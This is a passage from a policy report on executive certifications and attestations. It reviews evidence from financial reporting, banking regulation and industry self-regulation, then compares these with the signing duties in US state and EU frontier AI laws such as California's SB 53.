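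If the certifications had given investors new information, share prices should have moved when they arrived. Economists test this with an event study, in which they estimate how a share normally moves with the market and treat any difference on the day in question, called the *abnormal return*, as the effect of the event. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, applied this method to the 688 companies. It found no abnormal gain for those that signed and no abnormal loss, on the day after the deadline, for those that had failed to sign. Haslem's explanation, as Yeager reported in *FSU researcher* (2007), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

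*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) came to a different conclusion about 40 of the same companies, all bank holding companies. Their shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% on the day they certified, too little to rule out chance. But the first two to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% on average on 31 July, the day they did so. Shares in the companies that had not yet certified also rose that day, by 0.45% to 0.75%, perhaps because investors concluded that they would certify too. Each company's gain on 31 July plus its gain on its own certification day averaged 0.85% to 1%.

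Both results can be right. The 40 bank owners made up less than 6% of the 688 companies, so if they gained 1% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.06%, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in share prices. A study that measures share prices only on the day each company signed will also miss a gain that came two weeks earlier, when investors worked out that the company was going to sign, so it would have found no effect even for Hirtle's bank owners.

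A signature might also be worth more at a bank than at an ordinary manufacturer, because outsiders struggle to judge the quality of a bank's loans and so may have had more doubts for it to remove. Hirtle found that the gains were larger at companies with more loans to businesses and on commercial property, which are particularly hard to value. They were also larger where two rating agencies disagreed about the company's debt, by about 0.7% for each step between the ratings.

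Hirtle also checked the 25 next-largest bank owners, to which the order did not apply, and found no gain on the same days. This makes it less likely that general good news about banks explains the result. Over the following five quarters, analysts' forecasts for the certifying companies also moved closer together relative to forecasts for the other 25. Still, 40 companies is a small sample, and the clearest gains came from two of them.

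The result for companies in general is not settled either. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) also studied the 2002 order and found positive abnormal returns, on average, for the companies that certified. A rise in the share price would show only that investors believed the certification, not that the accounts were accurate.

A signature is probably more informative when it is voluntary. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives had voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. Executives who know their accounts are unreliable can choose not to volunteer, but once certification is compulsory they have to sign or cause a scandal, and most will sign. The study concludes, more hopefully, that compulsory certification may increase the credibility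 of companies that would not have volunteered. That can only happen if the threat of punishment makes them behave better or keeps some of their executives from signing.

A brokerage's cybersecurity is even harder to judge from outside than a bank's loans, so a signed certification of it could in principle be very informative, if brokerages with bad systems did not also sign.

### When it pays to admit a weakness

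Rice, Weber and Wu wanted to know what happened to companies that failed to report their weaknesses. They compared the 134 that had given a warning before restating with the 525 that had not, and adjusted for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the stock market took the news. The companies that had given a warning fared no better on any of four measures, and mostly worse:

- SEC enforcement action was about 6% more likely.
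- Class action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely.
- The chief executive or finance chief was 15% to 26% more likely to leave within a year.
- A change of auditor was 6% to 9% more likely.

(The association does not specify whether these are percentages or percentage points.) The pattern was the same for companies that showed signs of deliberate misreporting. According to the researchers, this is because a company that has disclosed a weakness can no longer claim ignorance of it, which makes a case against it easier to win.

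Global Compliance News, a legal website, warned companies not to treat the study as a guide to disclosure, because the SEC would quite likely take action against individuals if it found that they had deliberately withheld a known weakness. The study also compares only companies that restated their accounts, so it leaves out any company that avoided a restatement because disclosing a weakness led it to fix the problem.

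The problem can be put as a simple condition. Take a firm that knows about a weakness and has to decide what to file. If it discloses the weakness, it bears a cost *D*, which may include dearer loans, legal fees and extra attention from the regulator. If it conceals the weakness, there is a probability *p* that someone finds out, in which case it pays a penalty *F*. A firm that cares only about money will file honestly if

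*p* × *F* > *D*.

If disclosure costs a firm $300,000 and the penalty for a false certification is $2 million, the chance of detection must exceed 15% to deter concealment. If the regulator investigates only after a breach, and the chance of a breach is 5%, concealment costs the firm $100,000 on average, so it will conceal.

To make concealment cost more than disclosure, the regulator can raise the penalty or the chance of detection. If the chance stays at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $6 million. Alternatively, the regulator could order independent assessments of a randomly chosen fifth of all firms each year. If an assessor finds the weakness four times out of five, the chance of detection rises from 5% to about 20%, which is enough without a higher penalty.

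Now suppose that the regulator also fines firms $200,000 for the weaknesses they admit. Disclosure then costs $500,000, and the chance of detection needed for honesty rises from 15% to 25%. The random assessments are no longer enough:

| What the regulator does | Chance of detection | Penalty for concealment | Expected cost of concealing | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
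| Waits for a breach | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | Conceal |
| Waits for a breach, with a bigger penalty | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | $300,000 | Disclose |
| Orders random assessments | 20% | $2 million | $404,000 | $300,000 | Disclose |
| Orders random assessments and fines admissions | 20% | $2 million | $404,000 | $500,000 | Conceal |

(The table rounds the chance of detection with random assessments, which is 20.2%.)

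These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with New York's acknowledgement of noncompliance, which is not a safe harbour. A regulator can avoid the problem without forgiving everything, as long as it keeps the penalty for an admitted failing well below the expected penalty for a hidden one.

Rice, Weber and Wu's finding is worse than a small fine for honesty. In their sample, the companies that had disclosed a weakness were also more likely to suffer when something went wrong later. If a failure comes to light with probability *q*, and costs the firm *H* if it hid the weakness and *A* if it had admitted it, then the firm will be honest only if

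*q* × (*H* - *A*) > *D*.

What counts is therefore the extra penalty for having hidden the weakness. If *A* is as large as *H*, as the study suggests, the left side is zero or less and the firm has no financial reason to be honest, however likely the failure is to come to light. Better detection would not help. (In practice a firm that discloses a weakness is also more likely to fix it, which lowers its own *q* and counts in favour of honesty.)

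The condition also has to hold for the person who signs, who may face quite different consequences from the firm. In the New York cases, companies paid the penalties and no executive did, while the executives in the study were more likely to lose their jobs if they had disclosed a weakness. An executive in that position has a personal reason to keep quiet even when honesty would cost the company less. Berich's $851,000, by contrast, gave someone who knew about the weakness a personal reason to report it.

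Finally, the condition assumes that the signer knows about the weakness. For an executive who never looks, *F* is zero unless there is also a penalty for failing to inquire, like the one the SEC imposed on Davis.

### From accounts to cybersecurity

Little of the accounting evidence directly concerns computer security. According to Accounting Today, 5.63% of the control failings that auditors reported between 2004 and 2011 involved IT security and access. Accountants care about these failings because someone might use them to alter financial figures, so the failings cover only a small part of what a cybersecurity programme has to protect.

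The incentives are similar in financial market infrastructure and frontier AI. In both fields, an insider describes controls that outsiders cannot see, admitting a failing is damaging, and the recipient rarely checks. The condition for honest filing does not depend on what the certificate covers.

The error rates carry over much less well to cybersecurity, which has no equivalent of a restatement. When a company restates its accounts, researchers know that the original figures were wrong and can check what management had said about the controls. Breaches are a poorer guide to the quality of a firm's security, because determined intruders can get into well-run firms and may not target a badly run one for years. Researchers therefore cannot easily assemble a group of firms that certainly had bad security and check what each had certified.

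False statements about security are probably also less likely to come to light than false statements about accounts. Accounts have to agree with bank balances and customers' payments, and an auditor checks them every year, whereas a server that accepts a password alone may not conflict with any other record. But some security controls are easier to test than accounting controls, because an assessor can try to log in with only a password. An independent check could therefore do at least as much good in cybersecurity as it has in accounting, if someone orders it.

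## Does signing change what firms do?

Preparing a certification can make a firm safer even if the certification is false. Suppose an officer who has to sign in April gets staff to repair nine faulty servers, but they miss a tenth. The certification is false, but an intruder has nine fewer ways in. The share of certifications that are false therefore can't show whether signing is worthwhile.

People who expect signing to improve conduct usually think either that signing might make a person more honest or that personal responsibility might make a manager more careful. Sceptics expect firms to improve their paperwork without changing the underlying work. Psychologists have run experiments on whether signing makes people more honest. The evidence on responsibility and paperwork is much messier, because no one has randomly assigned some banks to have accountable managers and others not to.

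### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. The theory was that signing at the top makes people think about ethics while they can still decide what to write. Moving a signature line costs almost nothing, and governments around the world tried to use the idea.

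The paper reported two laboratory experiments and one field experiment. In the laboratory, participants did a paid task and then stated their earnings and travel expenses on a tax form. They signed a declaration, either above or below the figures, that the return was correct to the best of their knowledge and belief. The researchers knew how well each participant had done, so they could measure cheating. Fewer people cheated when they signed above the figures. But the samples were small, at 101 and 60 people, according to Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*.

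All five original authors were among these colleagues, and the team could not reproduce the effect. Three members of the team first ran five experiments with other tasks, such as reporting dice rolls or claiming to have solved anagrams, some of which had no solution, and found no effect. The whole team then repeated the larger of the 2012 laboratory experiments with 1,235 people, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting even a very small effect. Where people signed again made no difference. Participants cheated either way. In the dice experiment, honest reports would have averaged 13, but the actual averages were about 14.5 and 14.8.

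In 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the field experiment's data. A car insurer had supposedly asked thousands of customers for their odometer readings, and those who signed at the top had admitted to driving about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom. But as many customers had apparently driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. The new readings also included no more round numbers than chance would produce, although people often round large numbers when writing them by hand. Data Colada could not tell from the data who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021).

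The position of the signature matters little for an executive attestation, because the officer normally signs after staff have prepared everything. It matters more whether signing is better than not signing, and Kristal and colleagues explicitly left that open. Two experiments had found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, while an unpublished one had found that people who signed first cheated less than people who did not sign. Other laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after they pledge to be honest.

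We could not infer much about executives from the laboratory experiments, even if the results were clear. Participants in the 2020 experiments could gain at most $50, mostly at no risk, and reported their own scores, which they knew. A chief executive may have a career at stake and mostly vouches for other people's work, and a moral reminder can't help if the executive doesn't know that the statement is false.

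### What British bankers reported about themselves

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a better test of personal responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wanted it to encourage individuals to take more responsibility for their actions and to make it easier to hold them to account. The PRA has fined TSB's former technology chief under the regime over his assurances about a supplier.

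In early 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94% of the senior managers who responded thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the units that administer the regime inside firms.

These figures are less impressive than they look because of whom the PRA asked. Each firm's first set of answers came from the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime, and the second set came from the people who ran it day to day. Both groups were unlikely to tell their regulator that their own programme had achieved nothing. The PRA acknowledged that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates calls for caution. A smaller share of the senior managers, 83%, reported an improvement in how they and their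 immediate colleagues worked.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 financial institutions. This criticism is weaker, because the response rate was high and asking a thousand more people in the same position would have reproduced the same bias.

The PRA also cited a survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Ordinary employees have less reason to praise the regime. But the survey covered a wider population over time, and there was no comparison with banks outside the regime, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the regime caused.

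Records of what firms did are less encouraging. A firm must notify the PRA when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, although there were roughly 7,850 senior posts. Either few senior managers broke the rules or firms rarely disciplined those who did. Firms cut the pay of people responsible for serious failures, but the PRA could not show that the regime had led to more or larger cuts.

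The regime has probably made its clearest difference to supervision. About 70% of PRA supervisors reported that it had helped them hold individuals to account, and in their letters to firms they increasingly ask for a named manager to take charge of a particular risk. This change is modest, but it is easier to believe than a transformation of culture because the letters document it.

Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry for *Accountability in UK Financial Services*. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them. Others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk, which is consistent with the PRA's survey, where half of firms reported more risk aversion. A manager may keep detailed records because they are thinking harder or because they are building a defence, and a regulator reading the file may not be able to tell which.

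There is less evidence that personal liability drives away good candidates. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had caused them no difficulty in filling senior posts, and Hickman and Brener's interviewees did not confirm stories of candidates demanding "danger money". Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found a real shift in attitudes to risk at the top, but less sign of one among other staff.

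Academic reviews are less favourable than the official one. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concluded that the regime suits its purpose in principle but falls short in practice. Keller and Kokkinis, in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, argued that it can help supervisors identify the "external layer" of a good culture, meaning its tangible artefacts and behaviours. That is useful, but this layer is also the one a firm can most easily fake.

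The British government intends to keep personal responsibility but remove much of the paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) announced plans to remove from statute the requirement to certify each year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. Large firms had complained that this meant thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents described the certificate as a formality. A small minority defended it as a way of extending accountability below the top. Most of the firms that wanted it gone would save money, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. Still, a manager who signs hundreds of similar certificates a year is unlikely to think hard about each one.

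The government and regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). The rest need legislation. The law firm briefing *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (HFW, 2026) reported in about May that a bill contained the necessary reforms. HM Treasury also plans to align a parallel regime for clearing houses, securities depositories and exchanges with this one. Parliament created the parallel regime in 2023, but it is not yet in force.

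### Where manipulation went after Sarbanes-Oxley

Managers can dishonestly meet an earnings target by adjusting *accruals*, the accounting entries for income and costs that have not yet turned into cash. For example, a company that expects customers to leave $10 million of bills unpaid can record a likely loss of only $6 million and report $4 million more profit. Managers can also meet the target through wasteful business decisions, known as *real earnings management*, such as cutting research or offering discounts in December that bring forward January's sales.

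Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) compared the two methods in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell. Real earnings management declined before the Act and rose after it.

Managers probably switched from manipulating accounting estimates to cutting spending because it carried less legal risk. An auditor can challenge an estimate of unpaid bills but can hardly challenge a decision to spend less on advertising. A chief executive who cuts research to meet a target can also truthfully certify that the accounts are fair. Investors might have been better off with the dishonest estimate, since an accounting entry reverses in time, while an abandoned research project may never be resumed.

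The study compares the periods before and after the Act, so it cannot isolate the effect of the signature. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required assessments of internal controls. The Enron and WorldCom scandals, and the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, would have frightened managers even without a new law. The study is still good evidence that conduct changed, and that some of the change was a move out of reach of the new rules.

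The same could happen with cybersecurity. A bank that attests to Swift's 26 mandatory controls has a reason to spend its next dollar on one of them, even if its worst weakness is elsewhere, so whoever writes the list influences how the bank spends its security budget.

### How a programme becomes ceremony

*Ceremonial compliance* means adopting the form of a control, such as a policy or a signature, without changing the work it is meant to govern. It need not involve lying. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how it can happen.

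In Meyer and Rowan's account, outsiders often can't judge an organisation's work, so they look for structures they associate with good work, such as a safety department or a written policy. The organisation adopts these because they bring legitimacy, and with it customers, funding or a licence. But the official procedures may not suit the daily work. The organisation can't drop them without losing its legitimacy, but following them strictly would slow everything down. It therefore keeps the procedures and lets the daily work depart from them, which they called *decoupling*. This lasts as long as everybody avoids close inspection and assumes that everybody else is acting in good faith.

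For example, a security committee might meet every month, approve a policy on software updates and keep minutes. The engineers postpone the updates because they break an old trading system. The committee never asks for a list of servers, and the engineers don't offer one. The head of security can still truthfully attest that the firm has a policy and a committee.

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how vague laws encourage this. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not specify how employers should comply. Many employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices and written procedures, which were visible whether or not they changed who got hired. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues argued that courts had come to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped to define the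 law they were supposed to obey. A rule that requires an "appropriate" cybersecurity programme carries the same risk, because what most firms already do tends to become the standard for what is appropriate.

Checking may not solve the problem if the checkers look at the wrong thing. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's system for controlling itself instead of the activity underneath. They can hardly avoid this in a large firm. But an auditor can then confirm that a bank has a process for reviewing security alerts without opening one, and the bank learns to improve whatever the auditor reads. The NSCC confirmation illustrates Power's argument. An officer attests that someone reviewed a programme, and the programme governs the controls, so the signature is several steps removed from the controls themselves.

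These theories are persuasive, but they may be too easy to confirm, because anyone who expects ceremony can find signs of it in almost any meeting minutes. They need testing against cases in which somebody measured the work itself.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry provides something close to a natural experiment. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

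King and Lenox describe the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Every member of the association, about 180 companies, had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required activities, not specific results. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually but chose its own target, and in practice could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the findings, signed by its chief executive.

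No outsider had to verify these assessments. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox set out two conflicting predictions about Responsible Care. Some scholars thought it could work without penalties, because laggards would be embarrassed in front of other chief executives, new values would spread, and companies would learn from one another. Many economists expected it to fail, because companies with poor records would join to hide among the good ones, and members would adopt the codes on paper while avoiding the expense. The programme might even leave outsiders worse informed, because it made companies look alike. Without it, their different responses to public pressure would have helped outsiders tell them apart.

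The results, published in 2000, supported the economists. Members did not improve their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies, and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Companies were not assigned to Responsible Care at random, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their pollution, and the comparison can't show what members would have done without the programme. But it does show that a chief executive's signature on a yearly self-assessment is not enough to make members perform better than non-members.

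Like Responsible Care, the NSCC confirmation has flexible standards, a compulsory signature and little outside checking. Clearing houses have more power over their members than trade associations do, but both face the free-riding problem that *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes.

### Which firms keep their commitments?

Some firms do follow through on their commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to organisations that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel wanted to know when plants that committed to this self-policing really improved.

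Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, or if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

Close surveillance helped, while threats did not. One plausible reason is that a plant that volunteers without being threatened probably wanted to improve anyway, whereas a threatened plant may promise whatever will make the regulator leave it alone. Under regular inspection, both know that someone will notice if they stop trying.

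This counts against compulsory attestations, because a brokerage that must sign to stay connected is more like the threatened plant than the one that volunteered. The result for poor compliers is more troubling, because those are the firms a clearing house or regulator worries about most. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

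### The US government's software attestation

The US government recently abandoned a large attestation programme before anyone had published a measurement of its effects. In response to President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, the US standards institute, NIST, produced a framework for developing software securely (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then directed federal agencies to have their software suppliers attest that they had followed NIST's guidance.

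The suppliers used a common form written by CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign it. The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, and CISA collected the signed copies in a central repository.

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement, criticising the policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB also objected that the policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the attestation form, according to Morrison Foerster's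 *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), but each can now set its own requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

The decision was not a complete surprise, because the Trump administration had already retracted a directive to write the form into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds 'unproven and burdensome' Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) reported dismay among experts, and Morrison Foerster expected the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for suppliers. A company that used to prepare one form may now face a different questionnaire from every agency, which could easily be more work.

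Steve Lipner, director of the software security industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode had not found the attestation especially burdensome. The group's main concern had been that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. Lipner argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements and produce the evidence as part of its normal work.

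Lipner is probably right about companies with mature programmes, but if so, the form can't have changed much at those companies. If it did any good, it was at companies that had to build a mature programme, and they found it burdensome. A complaint about cost may therefore come from a company that is wasting time on forms or from one that is building the programme it lacked. OMB published no figures that would distinguish the two cases.

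Calling the attestation form "unproven" is fair, because there seems to be no public study of whether suppliers that signed it wrote safer software. But nobody had shown that it failed either, and it had been in use for less than two years. The government could have compared the flaws found in suppliers' products before and after they signed, and it still can, because it has the signed forms.

### When signing can be expected to work

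None of this evidence isolates the effect of a compulsory signature by an executive, so the conditions for success have to come partly from reasoning. For signing to improve a firm's controls, four things have to happen in order:

1. The prospect of signing makes somebody look at the controls.
2. That person finds the weakness.
3. Someone with enough money and authority can fix it in time.
4. Fixing it looks better to the signer than signing anyway.

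If any step fails, the weakness remains even though an executive has signed. If each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, signing leads the firm to fix only about 24% of weaknesses (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Penalising officers for failing to inquire encourages them to look for weaknesses, and so does requiring few signatures. Experience with Britain's staff certificates suggests that people stop looking when they have to sign too often. Specific statements also make weaknesses easier to find. An officer needs a list of servers to state that every server requires a second login step, but needs only the programme itself to state that the firm has a comprehensive one.

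Fixing a weakness takes time and money, which NSCC's long notice and New York's requirement for two signatures help to provide. Firms with poor records are also most likely to fail at this step, because signing a form does not remove the causes of a poor record, such as old systems and a shortage of skilled staff.

Whether the signer then prefers fixing problems to signing a false statement depends on the balance of detection and penalties, which is the condition for honest filing. Short and Toffel's results suggest that visible inspection matters most to this choice. Cohen, Dey and Lys's suggest that the statement must also cover the results the recipient cares about, or firms may improve the part they sign for at the expense of the rest.

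A recipient with limited resources should therefore rely on signatures mainly for firms with good records and send its inspectors to the others. Requiring every member to sign the same form, with no inspections, does the opposite, because it places the greatest burden on the firms that need it least.

### How an examiner could recognise ceremony

Meyer and Rowan's account implies that ceremonial compliance survives because firms keep their paperwork separate from their actual work, so an examiner can look for it by comparing the two. The signs below are inferences from the theories and cases, and nobody seems to have tested how well they predict bad security.

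| Possible sign of ceremony | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to sign never leads to a repair | The dates of signatures with the firm's records of repairs and spending | The controls were already good |
| The signer cannot describe what the last review found | The signer's account with the reviewer's report | The review found little |
| Evidence appears only in the weeks before the deadline | The dates on test records with the period the statement covers | The firm tests once a year and says so |
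| The policy copies the wording of the published standard | The policy with what engineers say they do | A small firm used a template and followed it |
| A control never stops anything | Attempts that should have failed with the log of blocked attempts | Nobody has tried anything the control should block |
| The same finding returns every year under a new repair date | Successive review reports | The repair depends on replacing a large system |
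| The firm readily supplies summaries but resists access to raw records | The summary with a small sample of the records | The records contain customers' confidential data |

At Wilson-Davis, the small Utah brokerage, a careful examiner could have found at least two of these signs in an afternoon by interviewing the chief executive and entering one oversized test order.

A single warning sign proves little because it may have an innocent explanation, and firms that learn the list of signs can prepare for it. An examiner can make preparation harder by choosing a few controls at random and inspecting them before reading the firm's documents. Inventing six months of login records that agree with all the firm's other systems is much harder than tidying up a policy the night before a visit.

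## What must AI developers and their executives sign today?

California's frontier AI law does not require the chief executive of an AI developer to sign anything about catastrophic risk comparable to the cybersecurity statement that the chief executive of a small New York money transmitter signs every April. Lawmakers have mostly put the duties on the company, which must publish its safety rules, follow them and not lie about them. Bills that require a person's signature usually require an outside auditor's.

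### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue have lighter duties, according to a California Legislature analysis. A larger developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, 2025). The framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide when a model's abilities are dangerous.

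The words "implement" and "comply with" make the framework binding, so a developer that publishes rules and ignores them breaks the law, even if it has never claimed to follow them. However, SB 53 does not require the developer to state at regular intervals that it has complied. Every two years, a brokerage that ignores its own security policy must either sign a false form or fail to deliver one, whereas an AI developer that ignores its framework can say nothing about its compliance and may escape notice.

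California law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and followed their framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

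This exemption works like a knowledge qualifier with a duty to inquire. A developer that sincerely believed a false statement still needs reasonable grounds for the belief, and would struggle to show any if nobody had checked. But because no individual signs, it may be unclear whose belief counts. Suppose a press officer announces in good faith that the company tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, but an engineer knows that the test crashed halfway through and has said nothing. A court would have to decide what the company believed. That decision would be much easier if a named signer had a duty to ask the engineer.

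The legislature weakened these provisions before passing them, adding the good-faith exemption and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. If the chance of detection were 5%, as in the earlier example of a regulator that waits for a breach, a false statement would cost the developer $50,000 in fines on average. Delaying a new model to fix a safety problem could easily cost more. A developer caught lying would also lose customers' trust, which probably worries it more than the fine.

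The public can read the framework and the report that a developer publishes with each new model. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, but the law does not provide for inspections of the controls.

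Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. An outsider may therefore be unable to check a claim when the developer makes it, but an investigator could later compare it with the unredacted text.

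SB 53 relies partly on employees to report what outsiders can't see. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, according to the California Legislature's summary. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the Attorney General must also publish an annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures, with identifying details removed. Employee reports could matter a great deal, since MORSECORP's inflated security score came to light because its head of security sued. However, the final bill's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, who may be the ones running a developer's tests.

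Two companion measures from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover the outside organisations that verify or audit AI systems. They affect who checks a developer's statements more than who signs them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

### The statement that California nearly required

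SB 53 is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). SB 1047 would have required each covered developer to send the state a yearly compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

Earlier versions of the bill required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Perjury can carry up to four years in prison in California, but a person commits it only by stating something they know to be false, so opponents exaggerated the danger when they warned that founders could go to jail for misjudging what a model might do. Still, a clause that frightens honest signers encourages them to sign only the vaguest statement the law allows, even if no court would convict them.

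In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause and left civil penalties in its place. He also dropped the Frontier Model Division, so the statement, still signed by an officer, would have gone to the Attorney General.

Under the final text, the statement had to go beyond declaring compliance and assess the harm the model might cause and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent it. It also had to describe how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials the officer read, the tests that supported the statement and any third parties the officer relied on.

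This last requirement is better than anything in the financial certificates described so far. Paul Davis of Wilson-Davis did not know who at his brokerage was responsible for the market access rule, and he would have had to find out to meet this requirement truthfully. Knight Capital's chief executive could have met it, but a reader would have seen that he was relying on eight sub-certifications and could have asked what they covered.

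In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. He did not specifically criticize the officer's statement, so the veto is weak evidence that California would reject such a statement in another law. SB 53 nevertheless left the statement out.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The New York law gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

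The office that will run the scheme is part of NYDFS, which also enforces the state's cybersecurity certification. NYDFS therefore has years of experience with signed statements of a kind the AI laws don't require. If any state starts requiring a yearly certificate from AI executives, New York is the obvious candidate, although it might need new legislation.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law also provides for audits from 2028. Publishing frameworks before auditing them gives auditors time to build expertise, but until the audits begin, no independent assessor has to check the companies' claims, as was the case in the early years of Swift's programme.

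In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is for companies with the most capable models. They write a framework and, for each model, a report that explains why its risks are acceptable. They send both to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Independent evaluators must also examine the model, though the code allows exceptions, for example if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

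A company signs the code once, and the code's safety and security chapter does not require a named executive to certify each report. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only that chapter.

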